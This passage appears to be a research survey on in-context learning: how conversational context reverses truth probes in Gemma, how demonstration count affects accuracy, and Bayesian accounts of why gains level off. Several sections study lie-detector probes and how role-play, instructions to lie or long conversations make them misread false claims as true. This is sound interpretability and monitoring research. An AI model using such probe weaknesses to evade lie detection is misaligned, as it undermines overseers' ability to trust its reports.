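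In a warm-up experiment, the user said it was "opposite day", and the prompt then gave two wrong answers as examples. A probe trained without any earlier conversation had a negative margin on new science questions. The same happened with a probe for ethical and unethical answers, and with both probes in another model, Qwen3 14B.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally also the true one. In the later experiments, they therefore also trained it on opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify correct answers in both settings.

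### Which answers switched sides

They then replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had written the replies. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the topic went from positive to negative in both conversations, even with the improved probe. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy percentages show.

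| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Results for general facts probably stayed the same because neither conversation gave the model a reason to answer those questions differently. The opposite-day instruction applied to every question, and it did change the results for general facts. Answers about the model's identity did not get worse after the consciousness conversation, but they did after the one in which the model had called itself a god.

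The percentages are consistent with sets of only 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras, so they are rough. The researchers counted a denial as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", but it is debatable whether that question has a known answer, so the chakras conversation is the better test.

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where the probe first detected factuality reliably. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because that model follows long contexts less well.

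### Whether a role explains the shift

Lampinen and colleagues think the model represents answers according to the role it is playing, without a deeper change in what it knows. Several controls support this interpretation. When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the results were similar, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the text. In a scripted argument between two models, the representations flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. After the chakras conversation, one extra exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

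Stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed almost nothing, and one about a language model gaining consciousness changed the margin only somewhat. This comparison is looser because the stories also made different claims from the conversations. A closer control would present the same claims about chakras once as the model's replies and once as a character's lines in a story.

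In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that playing a role can change what a model says while barely changing its representations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then measured how a truth probe scored false claims those people would have believed, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The probe scored these claims a little higher than other false claims on the same topics, but still scored them as clearly false.

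One version of the experiment established the role with up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the person's life. These pairs work much like demonstrations. The model adopted the persona more strongly as the number of pairs increased, but again its representation of truth changed little.

A role alone is therefore not always enough to reverse the representations. One difference is that the model in the chakras conversation had already made many of the false claims itself, whereas the biographical pairs only gave it an identity. The probe might give a different result if the model first defended the aether as Darwin for several turns.

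Another possibility is that the model retrieves the fact and then converts it into the answer the context calls for. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found such a process when they instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie. The directions separating true from false statements were nearly parallel in the honest and lying conditions at first, then turned until they were almost opposite in later layers. The same happened when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no falsehood.

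Yang and colleagues also copied the average activity of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones. This changed both the answers and the direction, which suggests a common cause but doesn't show that the rotation itself produces the lie. The Gemma conversations don't quite fit the two-stage pattern, because the topic answers were already reversed in the first layers where the probe worked. The models and prompts differ, so this is only weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

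A more direct test of the role explanation would measure the role separately. Anthropic examined three models and found that the main direction along which personas differ in each one reflects how much a persona resembles a typical AI assistant. Researchers could track a model's position along this direction during the chakras conversation and check whether the factuality margin falls as the model moves away from the assistant end.

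### Using a probe in a new context

Lampinen and colleagues warn against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning outside the contexts used to find it. By the end of the chakra conversation, a lie detector built on their probe would label false claims about chakras as true. They raise the same concern about methods that break hidden states into features and give each feature one fixed interpretation.

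Lampinen and colleagues also found that shifting the hidden states along one direction, at the position just before the answer, normally made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same shift unexpectedly made "no" more likely, although after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. Because this is a different direction at a different position, the experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction itself influences answers.

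A model may still represent the truth even when a probe for it gives reversed answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally prompts, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could be detecting either one.

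In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 when the model faced a rival, so it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of prompts scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore still contained the information, though the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of the value from the prompt.

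Retraining a probe for each context can also give misleading results. In one case, Jayabahu compared two probes that both scored perfectly with allies. On the same rival prompts, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the one carried over from another prompt scored 0.986. An apparent change in the model may therefore come partly from retraining the probe.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for training data that would make probes more reliable. They collected answers from models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first column below, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt. In the second, both follow the character's prompt, so the probe can't rely on the difference between prompts. The scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

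| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Many of the older probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe in the last row avoided this because, in some of its training examples, the false answer was the one that followed instructions.

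Lampinen and colleagues used opposite-day prompts for a similar purpose, but their probe still reversed. Because von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, it is unclear whether long conversations are harder for probes or the von Klinski probe is better. Running the von Klinski probe on the chakras conversation would help settle this.

More varied training data seems to help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logic or facts about fiction, usually worked on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with the user, and did similarly badly when the prompt asked for dishonesty. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so there is a more general direction that narrow training misses.

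But the model may make little use of that general direction. When Ying and colleagues pushed hidden states along it, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased that preference.

### How straight a path the hidden states follow

Hosseini and colleagues compared kinds of context by looking at the path that hidden states trace from one token to the next. The idea behind this is that a straight path makes the next state easier to predict, because the model can extend the line. If $x_k$ is the hidden state over token $k$ at some layer, the bend between two successive steps is

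$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}\right), \qquad v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$$

**Trajectory straightening** is the reduction, since the first layer, in the average bend of the path through successive tokens' hidden states. Suppose three successive tokens have hidden states $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ at the first layer, so the path bends by 90 degrees. If their states at a middle layer are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, the path bends by 45 degrees there, and the straightening is 45 degrees.

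In Gemma-2-27B, the path through natural passages straightened most in layers 15 to 25. Shuffling the words greatly reduced the effect, so it depends on word order and not just on the words or the architecture.

On the 36-word grid, straightening and the scores of valid neighbours both rose as the walk lengthened from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Their correlation across five walk lengths was 0.99, but this is weak evidence of a link, because two measures that both rise with length would correlate even if they were unrelated. The hidden states also spread over fewer dimensions in longer contexts.

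Straightening on the grid might be a side effect of the map. Suppose each word has a fixed vector, unrelated to the others. The path then bends by 120 degrees across any three different words, and by 180 degrees when it returns to the previous word. A random walk on a 6-by-6 grid turns back 30% of the time, so the average bend is 138 degrees. If the words instead lie on a perfect flat grid, the walk sometimes continues in a straight line, and the average falls to 97 degrees. The path can therefore straighten by about 41 degrees without the model extending any line. This may not be the full explanation, since the grid was clearest in layer 44, well after the layers where Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening.

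For ordinary demonstrations, they split each example into the question ("Q: Latvia"), the fixed text before the answer ("A:") and the answer ("Riga"), and used eight examples before the final question. On the capitals task, the three parts behaved differently:

- The path over the question became less straight after one example and then changed little.
- The path over the fixed text kept straightening as examples accumulated.
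- The path over the answer showed no significant change.

Other tasks gave broadly similar results for the question and the fixed text, but no consistent trend for the answer. On multiple-choice riddles, the answer path was less straight with eight solved examples than with none.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule from examples. In the few-shot tasks, though, they analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly. They found that straightening over the answer did not follow the number of examples, but they could not tell whether it differed between right and wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong answers at a fixed number of examples would test the link between straightening and performance more directly.

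King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, nudged individual hidden states in two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, to test whether the path affects predictions. When the nudge lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, a sharper bend made the next prediction less certain. Nudges in random directions showed no reliable link between bend and certainty. These tests used narrative text, so the role of straightening in learning from demonstrations is still unknown.

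### Repeated examples and developing conversations

The definition task and the conversations test different kinds of stability. The definition task isolates the effect of adding similar examples, but representations that are stable in one format may not be stable in another.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to detect whether a model senses that it is being tested. Two directions built from different items with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity was only 0.37 when the wording differed. Adding items in one format can therefore make a result look very stable without showing that it holds in another format.

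Lampinen and colleagues changed the kind of context, but they couldn't isolate the effect of its quantity because every turn of a conversation adds new content. They also measured answers along a single direction and did not compare the relations among concepts. Their results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because a model could reverse true and false claims about chakras along that direction while still representing the moon as more like a star than a raisin. Researchers could test this by putting the chakras conversation before 24 definition demonstrations and using RSA to compare the resulting concept representations with those from the same demonstrations alone.

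The geometry also showed no sign of levelling off in the conversations. The margin reversed within a few turns, and in the argument it kept reversing. Even a flat stretch would be hard to interpret, because there might have been no new relevant claims in that part of the conversation.

In the experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, whether the change leveled off depended on the task. Straightening on the grid was still increasing at 1,024 tokens. In the capitals task, the path over the question settled after one example. The path over the fixed text was still changing at eight examples, well below the 24 demonstrations at which the geometry settled in the definition task.

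A chat can produce a plateau when its turns repeat the same kind of item. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, 90% of which had the same verdict. The earlier judgements biased the models about as much after 5 turns as after 50. *AMEL* did not measure hidden states, so it shows a plateau only in the models' answers, but the result suggests that repetition matters more than whether the prompt looks like a list or a conversation.

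## How accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations

Most studies of in-context learning record only the model's answers, so researchers know much more about accuracy than about the geometry or use of the model's representations. In this section, levelling off refers to accuracy. Accuracy levels off at about 24 demonstrations in the definition task, while in the grid-rule task of Matsutani and colleagues the gains shrink gradually up to 32. In some other tasks accuracy levels off before ten demonstrations, in some it is still rising after a hundred, and in some it peaks and then falls.

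### An early plateau and what averaging hides

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, measured accuracy with each number of demonstrations from one to 20. They tested eight models with 160 million to 13 billion weights on eight datasets, mostly classification tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. For each model and dataset, they drew five random sets of 20 demonstrations and put each set in 20 random orders, which gave 100 accuracy curves. On average, much of the improvement came within the first eight demonstrations, and later ones added little.

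The individual curves had no such plateau. Accuracy kept rising and falling up to the twentieth demonstration, and a given set could reach its highest accuracy at any number of demonstrations from one to 20. The invented accuracies below show how averaging can produce a plateau that no single curve has.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 50 | 74 | 60 | 80 | 66 | 82 | 72 |
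| Order B | 50 | 52 | 76 | 62 | 82 | 70 | 80 |
| Order C | 50 | 64 | 58 | 78 | 80 | 66 | 74 |
| Order D | 50 | 54 | 74 | 72 | 68 | 82 | 74 |
| Average | 50 | 61 | 67 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 75 |

From eight demonstrations onwards, the average rises by only 2 points. Over the same range, every order has at least one jump of 14 points or more between neighbouring columns, but the jumps cancel out in the average. Some of the jumps in the real curves may be noise, because Schoch and Ji scored each step on at most 256 questions. With 256 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is almost 3 points.

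Averaging can also make a sudden improvement look gradual. Suppose that four of the 20 demonstrations are decisive, and that accuracy jumps from 50% to 80% as soon as one of them appears. In a random order, the chance that at least one is among the first $k$ is

$$1 - \binom{16}{k}\Big/\binom{20}{k}$$

The average accuracy is then 56% after one demonstration, 69% after four, 77% after eight and almost 80% after twelve. The average curve is smooth and flattens soon after eight, although accuracy does not improve gradually in any single order of the demonstrations. An equally smooth curve for the average geometry would therefore not show that accuracy and geometry change together within a single prompt. Averaging is less of a problem for the definition task, because LLaMA3-70B's accuracy barely varied between sets of demonstrations.

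Schoch and Ji also found that a single demonstration could make accuracy much higher or much lower than with no demonstrations, depending on the example. They then built a prompt for Llama 2 13B from the examples associated with the highest average accuracy. The model's accuracy became steadier but was lower than with random examples. How much a demonstration helps evidently depends on the other demonstrations in the prompt, as one would expect if the model links examples to one another.

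### What the first few demonstrations convey

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for early plateaus. They tested models up to the size of GPT-3 on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave the models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct answers with random choices from the possible labels, so a clearly positive text might be labeled "negative". Performance fell by no more than 5 points in nearly all the models, and the average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

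Other changes to the demonstrations reduced performance more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but by very little when the model scored the text given each label. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by conveying the topic of the inputs, the set of possible labels and the format.

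Performance improved little beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random. One explanation is that accuracy levels off early because the first few demonstrations provide most of what the model learns from examples.

Later results show that this account applies only to certain tasks. In the definition task, mismatched pairs cut the accuracy of several models to almost zero. The answer in that task can be any of a vast number of words, so the demonstrations can't give the model a short list to choose from.

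The correctness of demonstrations may also matter more when there are many of them. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used geometry problems with written solutions as demonstrations. In a corrupted version, each problem kept its own final answer but had the first problem's solution steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Solution steps | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
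|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.62 | 67.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 57.62 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.17 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Corrupted | 67.01 | 70.56 |

Corrupting the demonstrations didn't reduce accuracy with 16 demonstrations, but reduced it by 1.3 and 2.5 points with 128. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations once there are enough of them. The percentages are consistent with a test of 479 problems, so the losses amount to only 6 and 12 problems. Qwen3-8B also gained 8.1 points from the additional corrupted demonstrations, compared with 9.4 from the correct ones, so most of its improvement didn't depend on the steps matching the problems.

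### Tasks that reward many demonstrations

If demonstrations mainly convey the set of labels, accuracy should level off later when there are more labels to learn. Suppose that a task has $L$ equally common labels and the prompt doesn't list them. After $n$ random demonstrations, the expected number of labels that have not yet appeared is

$$L\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)^{n}$$

With two labels, eight demonstrations almost always include both. With 50 labels, about 18 are still missing after 50 demonstrations, 7 after 100 and one after 200.

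The point at which accuracy levels off can depend on how the demonstrations are chosen, even for the same model and task. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on TREC, a set of questions with 50 category labels, using up to 200 demonstrations in steps of 50. Accuracy was still rising between 150 and 200 when the demonstrations were random, but hardly changed after 50 when they were the ones most similar to each query. The most similar questions probably carry the most relevant labels, so adding less similar ones helps little.

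*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) makes a similar comparison for detecting illicit promotion. With two classes, the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models improved up to 32 demonstrations and then levelled off, but with several classes, no model had a clear plateau even at 128. The models probably didn't level off at 32 because they couldn't handle long prompts, since they could evidently use 128 demonstrations.

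Researchers began to test hundreds of demonstrations systematically in 2024, when models could accept much longer prompts. *AdapShot* (2026) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first systematic study, which found substantial gains. It also reports that Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising, particularly in tasks with many labels, and that the order of the demonstrations mattered less.

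Newer models don't always need so many demonstrations. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the reasoning tasks from Agarwal and colleagues' study. Large numbers of demonstrations improved accuracy by more than one point on only eight tasks, including sorting words and finding translation errors. Average accuracy on those tasks rose from 87.1% with eight demonstrations to 91.0% with 100 or 150. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because Honda and colleagues selected the eight tasks because they showed a benefit. The mathematics and science tests showed no gain, perhaps because the model had already learned what it needed in training.

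Honda and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 summarise the demonstrations in a short "cheat sheet". With this summary and two demonstrations, GPT-4.1 reached 90.0% accuracy on the eight tasks using about a twentieth of the input. Most of what the extra demonstrations contributed could therefore fit into a short text.

Chung and colleagues give figures for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B on geometry and on questions about detective stories. Each demonstration included written reasoning.

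| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | Detective stories | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | Detective stories | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry is flat from 16 to 64 demonstrations and then rises by almost 8 points, so testing only up to 64 would have suggested a plateau. The detective results are less certain because the percentages appear to come from a test of only 154 questions. If so, GPT-5.2's rise and Qwen3-14B's drop between 16 and 64 demonstrations are each a change of eight correct answers.

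GPT-5.2 can also score above its flat curve on geometry. When Chung and colleagues rearranged the same 16 demonstrations so that their content changed more smoothly from one to the next, accuracy rose from 75.99% to 81.21%, whereas adding 112 demonstrations in the original order had made no difference. Accuracy varied little between random orders on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks the variation grew as they added demonstrations, so a curve from a single order is a poor guide to how the number of demonstrations affects accuracy on reasoning tasks.

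The effect of adding demonstrations also depends on the kind of model. Chung and colleagues found that adding worked solutions could lower accuracy on mathematics for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't produce extended reasoning before its answer. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which do produce such reasoning, improved consistently.

### When more demonstrations lower accuracy

Several studies from 2025 found that accuracy peaked and then fell as demonstrations were added. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, saw this pattern on mathematics problems in four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models designed for very long inputs fell sharply beyond 900 demonstrations. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025), a Mistral model classified table rows less accurately after 16 demonstrations. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues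 (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, call the effect "over-prompting" and found it in some of the models they used to classify software requirements.

In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They tested 15 models from 2024, giving them between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs from an unknown function and asking for the output for a new input. The models often stopped improving by 256 pairs. The accuracies below (%) are for 300 functions chosen because many examples should help.

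| Model | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

At most 1% of the prompts with 1,024 pairs exceeded the models' input limits, so missing text can't explain the decline.

Yan and colleagues then took 16 pairs and lengthened the prompt without adding information. In one version they repeated a single pair until it filled most of the prompt, so the model had to find the other 15 among the copies. In the other they repeated all 16 equally. If models had trouble finding the useful pairs, accuracy should have been lower in the first version, but it generally wasn't. The advantage of prompts with new pairs over these padded prompts grew at first, then shrank beyond 512 pairs. Yan and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant pairs but become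 distracted when they have to combine too many. However, the test may make finding them too easy, since 15 different lines stand out among hundreds of identical ones.

Another of their experiments supports the view that the information remains accessible. They asked models to write a program for the unknown function and ran it on the new input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs gave the right output 60.5% of the time with 256 pairs and 60.3% with 1,024, while the accuracy of its direct answers fell by 6 points. It could still work out the function about as often from the longer prompt. Mistral Large 2's programs got worse, partly because it failed to write one in about 12% of cases.

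Format errors, which are unrelated to the problem itself, can also lower accuracy. Honda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 made more of these errors on the mathematics and science tests when the prompt contained many demonstrations, and they attribute part of its drop in accuracy to them.

The length of the demonstrations may matter more than their number. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Ministral-3-8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The model solved 87.5% of them with only an instruction to reason step by step, 68.1% with three worked solutions in the prompt, and 26.5% with three much longer solutions to harder problems. Accuracy returned to about 68% when the prompt contained fewer of the long solutions, so that its total length matched that of the prompt with three shorter ones.

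Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes solved a problem from the demonstrations instead of the query. Using fewer worked solutions shortens the prompt and also leaves fewer problems that the model could solve by mistake, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. In the same study, three worked solutions *raised* the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, from 67.7% to 77.9%.

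Demonstration counts from different tasks are hard to compare because demonstrations vary in length. According to Honda and colleagues, 1,000 demonstrations from a dataset of sentence pairs take up about 45,000 tokens, while 150 from their reasoning tasks take up about 70,000.

### What a flat curve says about representations

An accuracy curve can flatten because the model has reached the highest score the task allows, because further demonstrations contain nothing new that it can use, or because the prompt has become too long for it to use them. The curve looks the same in each case, but changing the prompt in different ways can help distinguish the causes.

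After accuracy levels off with one set of demonstrations, a better set can still raise it. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) had models do arithmetic with addition before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. Accuracy levelled off at about ten demonstrations. On one set of problems, a version of Gemini 2.0 that reasons before answering scored 80.5% with ten random demonstrations and 87.0% with ten simpler ones, which the researchers had collected from problems the model got wrong.

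Condensing the demonstrations into a shorter cheat sheet is a way to test whether length is the problem. On Honda and colleagues' set of 100 MATH500 problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 82.3% with all 400 available demonstrations and 88.0% with the cheat sheet. The gap is uncertain because the test was small, but it suggests that the full prompt contained useful information that the model failed to apply.

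When accuracy stops rising, the concept representations may or may not have stopped changing, depending on the cause. If accuracy has reached a ceiling, the representations can keep changing without affecting any answer. If the demonstrations contain nothing new, the geometry of the representations will probably stop changing too. If the prompt is too long, the representations may have deteriorated, or they may be intact while the model makes format errors or answers the wrong question. Rising accuracy doesn't show that the relations among concepts are changing, because learning the labels or the format can also raise it.

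In the definition task, accuracy and geometry level off together. One may depend on the other, or both may stop changing once the demonstrations have made the task clear. The two versions of the illicit-promotion task would allow a better test, because accuracy levels off at about 32 demonstrations in one and is still rising at 128 in the other, which has several classes. Researchers could give a model the same texts in both versions and use RSA to track the relations among its representations of them. If those relations stopped changing after the same number of demonstrations in both versions, the later gains in accuracy with several classes would have to come from something else, such as learning the labels.

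## Mathematical accounts of why the gains level off

Theories of in-context learning explain the shrinking gains in different ways. In one, the model infers the task from the demonstrations, and the gains stop once it is nearly certain. In another, the model's hidden states are averages over the context, which change less as the context grows. Other results describe errors that remain even when the model knows the task and its hidden states have settled. The task-inference theory mainly makes predictions about accuracy, while the averaging theory mainly makes predictions about the geometry of the hidden states. None of these theories predicts how much the model uses its concept representations as demonstrations are added.

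### Inferring the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each training document has an unstated theme that governs how one word follows another. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the theme from the preceding text. Demonstrations such as "Albert Einstein was German" trigger the same inference, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the theme a latent concept, but it is closer to a task than to a concept such as MOON.

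If the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, its prediction is an average over all possible tasks $\theta$, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one, $\theta^*$, after $n$ demonstrations:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac1n \log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

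If $r_n$ settles at a negative value for every wrong task, the wrong tasks lose weight exponentially and only the right one remains.

Suppose there are two possible tasks, and the prior odds in favor of the right one are 1 to 100. Suppose also that each demonstration is three times as probable under the right task as under the wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 3), for example because the right task gives each demonstrated answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong task gives it 0.3. After $n$ demonstrations, the odds in favor of the right task are $3^n/100$.

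| Demonstrations | Odds for the right task | Probability of the right task | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 65.6 | 0.985 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 430,467 | 1.000 | 0.90 |

The fifth demonstration adds 16 percentage points to the probability of the correct answer, while the ninth through sixteenth together add one. The curve levels off at 0.9 because that is the model's probability of answering correctly when the task is known. The prior affects only the timing, so prior odds of 1 to 900 would shift the curve two demonstrations later without changing the plateau.

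The proof is difficult because prompts don't look like training text. A biography rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such junctions between demonstrations could mislead the model about the task. Xie and colleagues therefore require the evidence inside each demonstration, summed over its tokens, to outweigh the error from the junctions. When it does, the model's answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. The evidence comes from the inputs as well as the answers, which may be why Min and colleagues found that random labels often do little harm in classification.

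Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five themes. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 64, and with the length of each one. When the training text had only one theme, adding demonstrations didn't improve accuracy. When the prompts came from themes absent from training, the models failed to learn them. The theory doesn't explain two other results. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although the derivation treats the evidence as roughly a product over demonstrations, in which order shouldn't matter much. A 16-layer model was also more accurate than a 12-layer one (85% against 81%), although both predicted the training text equally well.

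The failure on new themes makes the random grids of Park and colleagues harder to explain, since no training text contains those layouts. A Bayesian model could still treat the layout as an unknown to be estimated, but with so many possible layouts the error may not fall exponentially. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an upper bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ on the error of the best predictor, where $N$ is the number of components in a mixture and $\tau$ is the length of the context. Doubling the context halves this bound, though the actual error could fall faster.

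*A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (2026) extends this analysis to exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the binomial. In its analysis, the error depends on both the number of demonstrations and their similarity to the query. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that the prompt template's influence on the output scores generally has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. In the definition task, replacing the arrow with another separator should therefore matter with one demonstration but hardly at all with 24. Xu and colleagues always used the arrow, so their data can't confirm this.

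### Evidence that counts for less and less

A constant likelihood ratio makes the model certain too quickly. With a ratio of 3, the odds after 24 demonstrations would be almost three billion to one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) keeps Bayes' rule but lets the evidence build up more slowly.

They start from the earlier finding that a model's surprise at the $n$-th demonstration (the negative log-probability of its answer) falls roughly as $L_\infty + A/n^{\alpha}$. Adding up the part above $L_\infty$ over $N$ demonstrations gives approximately

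$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

They take this as the total evidence for the demonstrated behaviour. With $b$ for the logarithm of the prior odds and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the probability of that behaviour is

$$p = \sigma\big(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big), \qquad N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

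$N^*$ is the tipping point, the number of demonstrations at which the two hypotheses are equally probable. If $\alpha = 0$, every demonstration counts in full and the formula reproduces the worked example, with a tipping point of 4.2. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the first demonstration still multiplies the odds by 3, the tipping point rises to 17.6. Reaching probabilities of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.985 then takes 16, 25 and 64 demonstrations instead of 4, 5 and 8. The formula takes the declining weight of later demonstrations from the observed power law without explaining it, so part of the levelling off is assumed.

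Bigelow and colleagues combined demonstrations with steering by a multiple $m$ of a fixed direction. In their theory, steering changes the prior, so it adds a constant $a\,m$ to the log odds however many demonstrations the prompt contains. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations in which a persona with a particular outlook answered yes-or-no questions, and fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's average answers. The predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. Another task, in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings, took substantially more demonstrations, as expected for a mapping with a low prior. The correlation for that task was 0.96. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same formula but needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona.

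Bigelow and colleagues calculated the correlations on steering strengths held out from the fit. But the fit used the whole range of demonstration counts at neighbouring strengths, so a high correlation doesn't show that the formula can predict a plateau from the start of a curve. The additive effect of steering is more informative. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a general push towards "yes" couldn't have produced this effect.

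In this formula, the probability levels off but the log odds keep rising as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so something inside the model should keep changing after accuracy has gone flat. Bigelow and colleagues report a hint of this in the length of the steering direction, which jumped after the first demonstration and then grew slowly in most layers as they used prompts with more demonstrations. But when they scaled the directions to equal length, those from longer prompts steered the model less effectively than the one from a single question, and they have no explanation for this.

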